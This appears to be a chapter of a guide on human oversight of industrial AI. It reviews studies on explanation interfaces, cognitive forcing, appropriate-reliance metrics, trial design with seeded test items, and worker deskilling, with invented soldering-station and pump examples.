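
### Whether human oversight is still feasible

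Some researchers doubt that people can provide the oversight that the law requires. Sterz and colleagues summarise the objections, many of them from Ben Green. There is little evidence that people and AI systems reliably make better decisions together than either would alone. People accept wrong outputs and overrule right ones, and training or confidence scores have helped only some of the time. Human oversight may also make a flawed system seem acceptable. Companies often introduce AI because people make mistakes, then ask the same people to catch the AI's mistakes.

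Sterz and colleagues reply that operators have caught automated errors in some studies, and that researchers increasingly understand what helps them do so. They consider the overall evidence mixed. The last objection is also weaker when people and models make different mistakes, as with the glowing buttons at the Turkish appliance factory.

In *Is human oversight to AI systems still possible?* (2024), an editorial in a biotechnology journal, Holzinger and colleagues warn that large neural networks and generative AI are becoming too complex for people to understand. They conclude that complete oversight may no longer be viable in some contexts, but that well-chosen human interventions and trustworthy design can still preserve safety and accountability.

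A model's complexity matters little when a worker checks a solder joint, which is just as visible however large the network that scored it. It matters more when an operator checks a recommended digester temperature, because a more complex model makes the recommendation even harder to question. Limits on how far the system may change the temperature would probably protect the plant better than asking the operator to approve each change.

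Green proposes requiring evidence that people can oversee a system before relying on them to do it. A plant can apply the same rule to its own inspectors. If they cannot catch enough of the AI's errors in a realistic trial, the plant should not count their approval as a safeguard. It might do better to spend the money on an electrical test at the end of the line.

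## Designing the explanation interface

Designers have to decide what the worker's screen shows, in what order, and what the worker can do in response. A screen that suits a ten-minute diagnosis would be useless on a fast line, so the design starts with the decision the worker has to make and the time available for it.

### The decision and the time available

Aharari (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability for Industrial Inspection*, compares two inspection jobs in the food industry. In a frozen-seafood plant, software uses a camera and a scale to judge the size and weight of hand-cut portions on a tray, and the operator confirms the verdict. On a packaged-food conveyor, a camera watches indicators that change colour if oxygen remains in the pack, and the operator steps in only when a pack fails. The tray operator makes one decision at a time and has time to look up measurements. The conveyor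 operator mostly watches, so the main risks are fading attention and too many alarms. Aharari therefore gives the tray operator a large verdict display with evidence on request, and gives the conveyor operator running totals with graded alerts.

Explanations should also suit the worker's role. *On the Importance of User Role-Tailored Explanations in Industry 5.0* (Mendoza, Sabol and Hoffer, 2023) describes an interface for the aerospace forging company voestalpine BÖHLER Aerospace. The researchers revised the interface with industry partners for almost a year. Machine operators have little time and need to catch only obvious mistakes in one process step. Field experts check the model's predictions against their own knowledge, and AI experts look for the reasons behind wrong predictions.

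All three roles share a main screen but get different explanations. The researchers plan to take these explanations from decision trees that imitate the main model. A shallow tree is easy to read but imitates the model less closely. Operators, who have the least time to question an explanation, could therefore get the least faithful one. Engineers should test each role's explanations separately.

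The EXPLAIN Project's guidebook recommends finding out what workers need by watching and interviewing them at their workplace, then writing each requirement as a question a worker might ask, such as "Has it happened before?" A designer can also note how many seconds the worker has to read each answer. An answer that takes twenty seconds to read doesn't belong on a screen that the worker has only five seconds to read. Designers can detect this mismatch in the station's records if workers routinely decide faster than anyone could read the explanation.

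### What industrial users asked for

The EXPLAIN project developed prototypes with companies in Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, and its guidebook reports what users thought of three of them.

| Prototype | What it shows | What users said |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts for froth flotation, which separates minerals from ore (ABB and Boliden) | Similar past situations, sensor trends, an uncertainty band and a choice of models | The sensor overview was more useful than the list of models; past trends drawn over current ones were confusing |
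| Warnings in a power plant (ABB and LEAG) | Contributing sensors, past cases, the expected signal, related alarms and a summary sentence | Contributing sensors helped most; the dashboard should appear on demand, and the AI should alert but not act |
| Circuit-board inspection (Prodrive and MEK) | A heatmap and a picture of a good component | The two worked well together; users wanted more interaction |

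The guidebook also found that operators often don't distinguish the model from the method that explains it. A poor heatmap may therefore make them distrust a good model.

Some of this work has reached industry. According to ITEA's *Human-centric, explainable AI for process industries*, a summary from the European programme behind the project, four prototypes reached technology readiness level 6 or higher, roughly a working demonstration in a realistic setting. Viking Analytics sells a vibration-monitoring tool, and Prodrive uses its inspection tool internally. This is good evidence that companies can build and run such interfaces, but we can learn little from it about workers' decisions.

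Morandini, Fraboni and colleagues (2025), in *User perspectives on AI explainability in aerospace manufacturing*, asked 15 professionals in managerial roles to sort 15 features of a planning and scheduling system. Twelve thought help texts would make the system more explainable, and twelve thought the same of error messages with guidance. Most considered technical jargon a hindrance.

The study names transparency of algorithms as the highest priority, but that ranking comes from at most seven of the 15 participants. Participants ranked features only within the group where they had placed them, and eight had placed transparency in the neutral group.

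Hemming, Ackermann and Kirschenbaum (2026), in *Towards Human-Centered Development of Explainable AI in a German SME*, had even fewer participants. They interviewed a lead coordinator and the chief executive of a maintenance company about software that suggests which skills a job requires. Both interviewees were very satisfied. The researchers plan to survey other coordinators with items from the System Causability Scale. So far, their dashboard has most clearly helped the developers, who used it to find job descriptions that were too short or full of ambiguous abbreviations.

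These studies record what people liked or said they needed, not whether they accepted more correct outputs or overruled more wrong ones. They are good for finding faults, such as the confusing overlay in the flotation display, but are a poor guide to what should appear first, because people may dislike the arrangement that helps them catch errors.

### AI output first, own judgement first, or output on request

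A worker who sees the AI output first may anchor on it, giving it too much weight and adjusting too little afterwards. Designers can counter this with cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt quick acceptance and make people think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* traces them to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and requirements to consider an alternative diagnosis.

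*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much interruption can tire people and reduce their performance.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs online with 199 people. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them in terms of carbohydrate reduction and similar flavour. For a quarter of the meals, it missed the main source of carbohydrates, so its suggestion was wrong.

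Some participants immediately saw the AI's suggestion and explanation, and some of them also saw a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. In the forcing designs, participants had to click to see the suggestion, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds. Others had no AI.

| | No AI | Output and explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: chose the right ingredient to remove | 49% | 8% | 27% |
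| AI wrong: followed the AI | – | 64% | 48% |
| All meals: chose the right ingredient to remove | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing reduced overreliance from 64% to 48%, but people still did much worse on these meals than people who had no AI. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't establish which is best.

Forcing also hardly changed the share of correct choices over all meals. Since it helped when the AI was wrong, we can infer from the averages that it hurt when the AI was right, lowering correct choices from roughly 72% to 67%. Part of that drop may be due to chance. But if the same figures applied to a model that was wrong only one time in twenty, forcing would lose more correct decisions than it gained. It could still be worthwhile where following a wrong output does much more harm than overruling a right one.

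Participants rated the forcing designs only a little worse on a five-point scale. They found these designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64), liked them slightly less (3.62 against 3.78) and trusted the AI slightly less (3.72 against 3.91), though the differences in liking and trust could be due to chance. People who liked a system better tended to do worse when its AI was wrong, so a plant that chose its screen by a satisfaction survey could easily pick the wrong one.

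Buçinca and colleagues found that when the AI was wrong, people who enjoy demanding thought chose the best replacement ingredient 11% of the time with forcing and 2% without. For other people, the rise from 3% to 6% could be due to chance. But forcing made both groups much better at finding the right ingredient to remove.

Experts may react differently from online volunteers. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's results immediately, and eight saw them only after recording their own diagnosis. The first group agreed with 71% of the findings the AI flagged, and the second group with 65%.

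The effect on accuracy was small. On findings that radiologists seldom dispute, those who judged first were right more often when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and less often when it was right (94% against 96%). Their overall accuracy was 90%, against 91% for the others, a difference the study was too small to establish. Judging first did not take noticeably longer, but these cases took two or three minutes each. An extra click matters more when a case takes five seconds.

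The radiologists who judged first revised only 70 of 10,560 answers. That was about 5% of the answers that differed from the AI's, even though the AI was more accurate than they were. They also found the AI less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Asking for a judgement first can make workers so independent of the AI that it barely affects their decisions.

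Later evidence is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports that people who see the AI output first are faster and more confident, while experts who make their own judgment first tend to neglect good advice.

Another option is to leave out the recommendation. In "evaluative AI", which *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) attributes to Miller, the system gives evidence for and against each possible answer, and the person decides. This suits diagnosing a fault with several plausible causes better than choosing between "good" and "defective".

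| What appears first | Main advantage | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| AI output | Fast, and directs attention to small defects | Workers accept errors that they catch when working alone |
| Worker's own judgement | Gives an independent second view | Workers almost never revise, even when the AI is right |
| AI output on request | Leaves confident workers undisturbed | Workers never open it, or open it every time without thinking |
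| Evidence without a recommendation | Keeps several causes in view | Decisions take too long, or workers just pick the longest list |

Showing the output first is a reasonable default for routine, low-stakes decisions. Having workers judge before they see the output is more attractive when errors have serious consequences and workers can form an opinion from the evidence on the screen. It makes little sense for a recommended digester temperature if the operator has no independent way to estimate the right one.

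### How much detail to show

Aharari proposes adjusting the detail to the model's confidence and the risk of the job. The suggested starting thresholds are 0.90 and 0.60:

- **Confidence above 0.90:** The screen shows only the verdict and a few figures.
- **Confidence between 0.60 and 0.90:** It adds a light overlay, with more detail on request.
- **Confidence of 0.60 or below:** It opens the full evidence automatically. In a high-risk job, it does so at 0.90 or below.

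When the model's confidence is 0.75, the interface would show a light overlay for a portion of fish but open the evidence for a pack that could make someone ill. This lets workers focus on doubtful cases. But an output with a confidence of 0.97 gets the least detailed screen even in a high-risk job, and a model can be wrong even when its confidence is high. A plant could also open the evidence for a random sample of high-confidence outputs, or for all of them where an error would be dangerous.

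The conveyor screen shows a prominent alert only for confident detections and a softer signal for borderline ones. This reduces alarm fatigue, but an operator could overlook the borderline packs, which most need human checking. Aharari has proposed evaluating workload, response times and errors but has not yet reported any results.

Oppermann, Diamond and colleagues (2025), in *A conceptual model for interactive visual inspection and labeling*, recommend adapting explanations to the worker's experience to avoid "explanation fatigue". Their proposal, based on two years of workshops and interviews with manufacturers and technology companies, is also meant to keep workers from losing the skill to question the AI. These aims can conflict, because trainees who always get the fullest explanations may never learn to inspect a part without them. Trainees therefore also need practice on parts with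 no AI support.

If an explanation has too little detail, workers open the second layer for nearly every item or walk to another screen to find the missing information. If it has too much, workers take longer to decide but make the same decisions.

### Asking what would happen

What-if controls let a worker change an input and see how the model's output changes. *Towards Visual Analytics for Explainable AI in Industrial Applications* (Kucher, Zohrevandi and Westin, 2025) reviews several such tools. Google's What-If Tool is for machine-learning practitioners, and Interact helps tyre designers. XAIProcessLens is a dashboard design for process industries.

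For her and his master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, carried out with ABB as part of the EXPLAIN project,

In *Improving Artificial Intelligence Through User Feedback in eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Systems*, Hashmati and Wärnberg (2024) designed a what-if control for pulp-mill operators. They interviewed operators, held one design workshop with designers and another with operators, and compared two versions of the interface by having users think aloud as they used them.

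The resulting graph shows a forecast of the kappa number, a measure of how much lignin remains in the pulp. The forecast changes when an operator drags in a planned action, such as a change in cooking intensity, or an outside influence, such as moisture in the wood chips. Once the real value is known, the graph also shows whether the forecast was accurate, which is especially helpful in a process whose effects take hours to appear. The evaluation included only a small number of expert users, which the thesis lists as a limitation.

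Mendoza and colleagues use a table to show the default settings, the AI's suggestion and a set that the worker can adjust within allowed limits side by side. A model predicts the resulting measurements for each set, so the worker can compare the suggestion with alternatives instead of just accepting or rejecting it.

Next to either control, the screen should display a reminder that the real process may respond differently, and a warning when a setting lies outside the range of past data. The system should also record its forecasts for changes that operators actually made. If those forecasts are often wrong, the plant should remove the control until engineers have improved the model.

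### Corrections, and how a wrong one spreads

A worker's correction can change one item, feed into future training or immediately affect other alerts. The safest option is to change the verdict on the item and queue the correction for review. The EXPLAIN Project's guidebook lists ways to collect corrections, including marks on the image, forms, free text and speech. In the pulp-mill interface, an operator can select part of a forecast, say that the predicted kappa number is higher than expected, name the affected sensors and add a comment.

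Retraining a complex model can take hours or days, so workers may see the same error many times after correcting it. The guidebook describes a quicker method, a "spam filter" that suppresses alerts similar to one a worker has dismissed. This saves time when the dismissed alert was false, but if the worker was wrong to dismiss it, the filter may also hide the next real fault.

Retraining can spread an error in the same way. At the invented soldering station, suppose ten of the 95 defective boards flagged each day have dull, grainy joints, and an inspector marks them as good because the flaw seems only cosmetic. As long as the model keeps flagging such boards, a colleague can still reject them. After learning from the wrong labels, the model may stop flagging them. Fifteen defective boards a day would then pass unseen instead of five, and the detection rate would fall from 95% to 85%.

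The station's figures would appear to improve, because inspectors would have ten fewer flags to check each day and would overrule 198 instead of 208. A wrong rejection is easier to discover, because the model keeps flagging similar boards and a repair technician may notice that nothing is wrong with them.

Clicking "accept" can also do harm if the system treats it as proof that the output was right. An error that a worker accepts without looking would then be used to train the next model. Training data should distinguish outputs that someone has confirmed by a test from those that a worker has only accepted.

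The guidebook warns that operators label similar situations differently, and suggests expert review and giving more weight to experienced workers' labels. But experienced workers on the same line may share a bad habit. A plant should also keep a set of laboratory-verified boards out of the training data, and reject any new model that misses more defects on them than the old one. Oppermann and colleagues propose a timeline of overrides, which could help show whether unusual corrections come from one shift, product or camera.

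Workers can correct the explanation as well as the output. For example, the model may correctly reject a bad part for the wrong reason, such as a mark on the fixture. CAIPI, a method in the guidebook, turns the worker's correction into extra training examples in which the irrelevant feature varies but the label stays the same. This can stop the model from relying on the mark. But if the worker flags a relevant area as irrelevant, the model learns to ignore that area on every part.

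People also need motivation to keep giving feedback, and Hashmati and Wärnberg conclude that statistics showing how the AI has improved are important for this. These statistics should come from the laboratory-checked items, because the soldering model would have seemed to improve as it got worse if it had been measured against the workers' own corrections.

Some parts need to be checked by another person or with another test. A "cannot tell" button means workers don't have to guess, provided that pressing it sends the part for that check. If nobody ever presses it, supervisors should find out whether workers are always sure or whether they lose time or credit by asking for help.

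### Screen one: a five-second board inspection

This design applies the evidence to the hypothetical station, where a worker checks 293 flagged boards and 194 uncertain ones each day. Nobody has tested the design as a whole.

1. **The photograph** fills most of the screen, next to a picture of a good joint of the same type. A thin outline shows the area that the heatmap ranks highest without covering the solder.
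2. **One line of text** states the criterion in question, such as "Solder must cover the pad." Process engineers write it for each type of joint or defect.
3. **Three large buttons** offer "good", "defective" and "cannot tell". The third sends the board to an electrical test.
4. **The outline stays hidden at first** on all the uncertain boards and on one in six of the flagged ones. The worker judges these boards unaided.
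5. **A second look** follows if the worker calls one of those flagged boards good. The outline appears, and the worker can keep or change the verdict. The system records both answers.
6. **A "stop and call" button** reaches someone who can halt the line. It lights up when the same joint fails on several boards in a row.

The interface shows the outline immediately on most flagged boards because the job is fast and because circuit-board workers in Senoner and colleagues' experiment did better with a heatmap than with a score alone. That experiment did not compare immediate and delayed heatmaps, so the plant can also use the hidden outlines to test which works better.

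Hiding some outlines also keeps workers from recognising the uncertain boards and approving them without a proper check. Mixed with 49 of the flagged boards, the uncertain boards form a group of 243, of which about 20 are defective. That is one in twelve, compared with one in 49 among the uncertain boards alone. About 33 of the 49 flagged boards are good, and workers will spend roughly three minutes a day giving them a second look.

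### Screen two: a ten-minute diagnosis of a pump warning

The technician already knows that the model has raised a warning, so they can no longer judge independently whether something is wrong, but they can still be asked for an independent judgement about the cause. The example uses the pump whose estimated risk of failure rose from an average of 10% to 70%.

| Minutes | What the screen shows | What the technician does |
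|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | The warning, the vibration and temperature trends with their normal ranges, and whether the model is approved for this pump | Stops the pump if it is dangerous to continue |
| 1–3 | The same trends and a list of possible causes, including a faulty sensor and "unknown" | Records the most likely cause before seeing the explanation |
| 3–6 | Evidence for and against each cause, the sensors' contributions, and three similar past cases with their logbook entries | Keeps or changes the diagnosis |
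| 6–8 | A what-if control for the sensor readings | Checks how much the warning depends on each reading |
| 8–10 | Buttons to stop the pump, take a manual measurement, book an inspection, call a vibration analyst or dismiss the warning | Chooses an action and gives a short reason |

Past trends appear beside current ones, not on top of them, to avoid the confusion users reported with the flotation display. Evidence about causes has to come from maintenance engineers as well as the model, because a risk score cannot distinguish a worn bearing from a loose mounting.

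If the technician enters a normal vibration reading, the estimate falls to 20%. The label beside it reads "Model's estimate for these readings, not the expected effect of a repair." If a manual measurement then shows that the vibration is normal, a sensor fault becomes the most likely explanation.

A dismissal applies only to this pump and expires after a set time, so one mistaken click cannot silence similar warnings across the plant. The technician's diagnosis does not go straight into the training data. The case stays open until a mechanic inspects the pump and records the bearing's condition, or until someone marks the cause as unknown.

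## Measuring appropriate reliance before and after launch

To find out whether an explanation helps, a plant has to compare workers' decisions with and without it on items whose true condition is already known. Overall accuracy and trust ratings are easier to collect, but both can be high even when workers accept the AI's mistakes.

### Why accuracy, agreement and trust are not enough

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance. Sixteen reported the accuracy of people's final decisions, eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they switched to its answer. A worker who accepted every output of a good model without looking would do well on all three measures, because they would always agree with the AI and be exactly as accurate as it is.

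People's reports of how much they rely on an AI only weakly predict how much they actually do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, self-reported reliance accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the AI's advice. Even a perfect questionnaire would only measure how often people follow the AI, not whether they follow it when it is right.

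*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared several of these measures. A simulated AI judged from photographs of meals whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients, and was right 75% of the time. It explained each answer with either four similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

In one experiment, 183 people did a proxy task, an artificial substitute for the real one. They saw the explanation and each meal's true fat content, and predicted the AI's answer. In the other, 102 people judged the meals themselves, and 65 of them had the AI's answers with explanations.

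| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: trust in the AI (1–5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Real task: trust in the AI (1–5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Real task: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real task: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People doing the real task trusted the ingredient list more than the similar meals, and 63% preferred it, but they caught fewer of the AI's errors with it. Their overall accuracy hardly differed, at about 74% with similar meals and 73% with ingredients, because the AI was usually right. People doing the proxy task preferred the similar meals, and they predicted the AI's answers equally well with both explanations. Asking factory inspectors to guess the AI's score from a heatmap would also be a proxy task and could mislead in the same way.

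Asking people to think aloud while they work has a similar problem. When 11 people did this during the real task, eight preferred the similar meals, as people had in the proxy task. The researchers suspect that talking made them examine the explanations more carefully than they otherwise would. Thinking aloud can help find a confusing label on a screen, but a plant should measure reliance while people work silently.

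### When the worker sees the output at once

If the output appears immediately, two rates describe the worker's decisions:

acceptance rate = right outputs accepted / all right outputs

overruling rate = wrong outputs overruled / all wrong outputs

Suppose workers at the invented soldering station accept 76 of the 95 correct flags (80%) and overrule 178 of the 198 false alarms (90%). Someone who accepted every flag would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second.

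The plant needs both rates because an explanation can make people more willing to accept advice, right or wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations raised a combined measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overruled 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper warns against taking the overall gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

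These rates don't show what the worker would have decided alone. An inspector who accepts a correct flag might have noticed the crack without it, in which case the AI didn't change the decision.

### When the worker judges first

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, solve this problem by recording the person's own judgement before the output appears. They then look only at items where the person and the AI disagree:

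relative AI reliance = times the worker switched to the AI's right answer / times the worker was wrong at first and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = times the worker kept a right answer / times the worker was right at first and the AI was wrong

In an invented test of 200 boards, a worker and the AI disagree on 40.

| Worker's first judgement | AI output | Boards | Worker's final decision | Result |
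|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 30 | Switches on 24 | Relative AI reliance = 24/30 = 0.80 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | Holds firm on 6 | Relative self-reliance = 6/10 = 0.60 |

Neither ratio includes the 160 boards on which the worker and the AI agree. If both overlook a crack, the defect goes undetected without affecting either ratio, so the plant should report these shared errors separately.

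Schemmer and colleagues asked 199 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised relative AI reliance from 30% to 39%, a statistically borderline increase. Relative self-reliance fell from 72% to 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. Trust was practically the same in both groups (4.45 and 4.40 out of 7), so a trust survey would not have detected the improvement.

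The experiment used reviews selected so that half of the model's advice was wrong, although the model was normally right on 86% of reviews. People working alone were right only about 55% of the time, so with the model's normal accuracy, they would have done better by accepting all of its advice.

An explanation can also improve one ratio and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations that only listed features, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. A supplier could truthfully advertise the higher AI reliance without mentioning the lower self-reliance.

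Asking people for a first judgement changes how they use the AI, as the experiments on cognitive forcing showed. If the station will show the AI's output immediately, the test needs to do so too. To estimate what workers would have decided alone, the plant can have them judge the same boards without the AI a few weeks earlier, so that they have forgotten most of the boards by the time of the test.

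### Relying too often and relying on the wrong items

A worker can follow the AI about as often as they should, but on the wrong items. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures errors in how often people follow the AI separately from errors in which items they follow it on.

Their "reliance level" is the share of disagreements in which a person goes with the AI. The worker in the example followed the AI on 24 boards where it was right and four where it was wrong, so 28 of the 40, or 70%. The AI was right on 75% of these boards, so the worker relied on it slightly too little, but that small difference hardly explains why the worker got ten boards wrong.

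The framework compares the worker with imaginary decision-makers who face the same 40 boards:

| Decision-maker | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Always follows the AI | 30 |
| The actual worker | 30 |
| Follows the AI on 28 boards, as the worker did, but chooses them perfectly | 38 |
| Chooses perfectly on every board | 40 |

The most that anyone could gain over always following the AI is ten boards. The two losses are shares of that possible gain:

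reliance loss = (40 − 38) / 10 = 0.2

discrimination loss = (38 − 30) / 10 = 0.8

Their sum is 1, so the worker achieved none of the possible gain. If all errors are equally serious, this worker did no better, despite ratios of 0.80 and 0.60, than if they had accepted every output.

The two losses need different remedies. Telling workers how accurate the AI is may correct how much they rely on it. To reduce discrimination loss, they need help recognising which outputs are wrong. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. The original researchers had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. People did rely on it too often, but this caused only a small loss. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust the AI less would not have helped much.

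A score of 40 may be unattainable because some errors leave no visible trace. Guo and colleagues therefore treat perfect choice as an upper limit. They calculate a lower one by grouping similar items and choosing either the person or the AI for each group, whichever is better. At the soldering station, the groups could be types of joint.

They also found that in one well-known experiment, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal combination of the two would barely have beaten the AI alone. A plant can check for this cheaply by having a few workers judge about 100 boards unaided. If the workers are hardly ever right when the AI is wrong, the plant should reconsider the human check before paying for a trial of explanations.

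### Designing the trial

Explanations should be tested against black-box support, where workers see the same outputs without explanations. In the 2020 meal experiment, people were right 46% of the time without AI, 68% with its answers alone and 74% with answers and explanations. Comparing only 46% with 74% would credit the explanations with a gain that came mostly from the answers. The study did not report how people without explanations did when the AI was wrong, so it cannot establish whether explanations helped people catch errors. A factory trial should report how workers without explanations do in those cases.

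A third group could see random heatmaps. Guo and colleagues describe an experiment on fake hotel reviews in which people did better with the AI's answer and a random heatmap than with the answer alone. A random heatmap contains no useful information, but it may have made people more willing to follow a model that was better at the task than they were. If workers at the soldering station do no better with real heatmaps than with random ones, they are not benefiting from what the heatmaps show.

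The participants should be the people who will do the job. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or online crowd workers. Since a plant may have only a dozen inspectors, each should check some boards with the heatmap and other boards without it. Half should start with the heatmap and half without, so that practice and fatigue affect both versions equally.

#### Enough wrong outputs

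An accurate model produces few wrong outputs on which to test workers. At 95% accuracy, 200 items contain ten wrong outputs. If workers overrule six of them, the overruling rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval (the range of true rates reasonably compatible with that result) runs from 31% to 83%. The acceptance rate for right outputs is much more precise because there are 190 of them. If workers accept 171, or 90%, the interval is 85% to 94%.

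| Test | Wrong outputs | Workers overrule | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 items, 5% wrong | 10 | 6 (60%) | 31% to 83% |
| 200 items, 20% wrong | 40 | 24 (60%) | 45% to 74% |
| 500 items, 20% wrong | 100 | 60 (60%) | 50% to 69% |

A trial needs roughly 150 decisions about wrong outputs for each version of the screen to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the overruling rate from 60% to 75%. If the AI is 95% accurate, it takes about 3,000 items per version to get that many. If the plant selects items so that a quarter of the outputs are wrong, 600 are enough. These calculations treat every decision as independent, but decisions by the same worker or about the same board tend to be alike. The plant should therefore spread the trial over as many workers and boards as possible and collect more decisions than calculated.

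When a test includes more wrong outputs, workers who notice that the AI is often wrong become more suspicious than they would be on the production line. Making a quarter of the outputs wrong is a reasonable compromise, but workers might still overrule the AI less often in normal production than in the test.

The plant also needs enough examples of each kind of error. At the invented station, about 135 of 200 flagged boards are false alarms, but missed defects are scarce, and the plant may have to collect them for months from electrical tests and customer returns.

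#### Misplaced explanations

A trial that includes only sensible-looking heatmaps cannot show how workers respond when a heatmap highlights the wrong area. Raees and Papangelis note that Morrison and others extended the reliance measures to cases where the output is right but the explanation is wrong, or the reverse.

| | Heatmap on the suspicious joint | Heatmap elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Flag is right | The worker should accept | The worker should find the defect and accept |
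| Flag is wrong | The worker should examine the joint and overrule | The worker should overrule |

The most informative test cases are defective boards that the system flags correctly but whose heatmap highlights a sound joint. If workers release these boards much more often than other defective boards, they are looking where the heatmap points, and a misplaced heatmap will lead them to miss defects. If the heatmap's position makes no difference, they are probably ignoring it. Engineers should take the misplaced heatmaps from stored outputs, since heatmaps moved by hand may look odd.

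#### Weighing errors by cost

In this invented result for one day's 293 flagged boards, a released defect costs €50 and a scrapped good board costs €5.

| | Black-box support | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags accepted | 76 of 95 (80%) | 86 of 95 (91%) |
| False alarms overruled | 178 of 198 (90%) | 168 of 198 (85%) |
| Accuracy | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| Defective boards released | 19 | 9 |
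| Good boards scrapped | 20 | 30 |
| Cost of errors | €1,050 | €600 |

Accuracy is the same, but the heatmap saves €450 a day. If it adds two seconds per board, the extra ten minutes of work are well worth it. If the costs were reversed, the heatmap would lose €450 a day.

Before the trial begins, the plant should write down these costs and the result it requires. Otherwise, someone can wait for the results and then choose a measure on which the new screen did well.

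### Seeded test items

After launch, the plant usually doesn't know which decisions were wrong. It can find out by seeding, which means mixing items with known answers into the normal work. At the soldering station, software could insert ten images of defective boards and ten of good ones each day, some with wrong AI outputs or misplaced heatmaps. Judging all twenty would take less than two minutes.

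The test must include good boards as well as seeded defects, because workers can catch more defects just by rejecting more of everything. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models people checking work without their usual automated tool. In the model, detection rises from 21.5% to 50.6%, with no improvement in skill, if the organisation tolerates false alarms on 20% of good items instead of 5%.

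Ten seeded defects a day add up to 200 in twenty working days. If workers recognise 160 of them, the station's rate is 80%, with a confidence interval of 74% to 85%. One of four inspectors would have seen about 50, and at the same rate the interval is 67% to 89%. Monthly results are therefore precise enough to detect a problem at the station, but not to rank individuals. Workers should know that the plant seeds items and why. If they expect punishment, they will try to spot the test images instead of the defects.

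Seeding also affects attention. People tend to miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare, which is a particular concern for the uncertain boards. Seeded defects make finds more frequent and may keep inspectors alert. But the detection rate measured with seeding could fall if the plant stops seeding. Short shifts and regular changes of task are sensible too.

Seeded images must never trigger a decision about a real board or enter the training data. The plant should also replace them regularly, because inspectors will remember an unusual crack.

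The hidden outlines on the proposed inspection screen also provide evidence. Workers first judge 49 flagged boards a day unaided, and about 16 of these are defective. If workers initially miss 20% of these defects, the second look gives the station about three cases a day, or 60 a month, for calculating relative AI reliance. The plant would have to test all 49 boards electrically to know which verdicts were right.

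### Whether workers lose skill

Workers who rely on AI for months may become worse at inspecting without it. They would then struggle during an outage and might also overrule fewer of the AI's errors. The best field evidence for this loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for growths in the bowel and software marks suspicious spots on the video.

The most widely discussed result comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and others at four Polish centres, summarised in Zhou (2025), *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. It covered 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% in the three months after. The confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

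The study was observational, so something other than lost skill may explain the drop. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the published objections: the patients in the before and after groups differed, the researchers did not report how long doctors spent looking, and the average number of adenomas per patient did not fall significantly.

Some of these objections are weaker than they sound. The later group included more men, who have more adenomas, so the change in sex ratio should have raised detection. The average number of adenomas fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a large drop even though it narrowly missed statistical significance. The missing inspection times are a more serious problem. Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of 28 years' experience to lose a skill, so they may instead have looked less carefully.

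A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. It found no decline in how often they detected a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
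| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's unaided results changed significantly. In some ways this is stronger evidence than the Polish study, because the researchers planned the comparison in advance and followed the same doctors throughout. But it doesn't rule out a moderate loss. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%. AI also didn't improve their detection, so they may have relied on it too little to lose any skill. Among the seven inexperienced doctors, three performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase.

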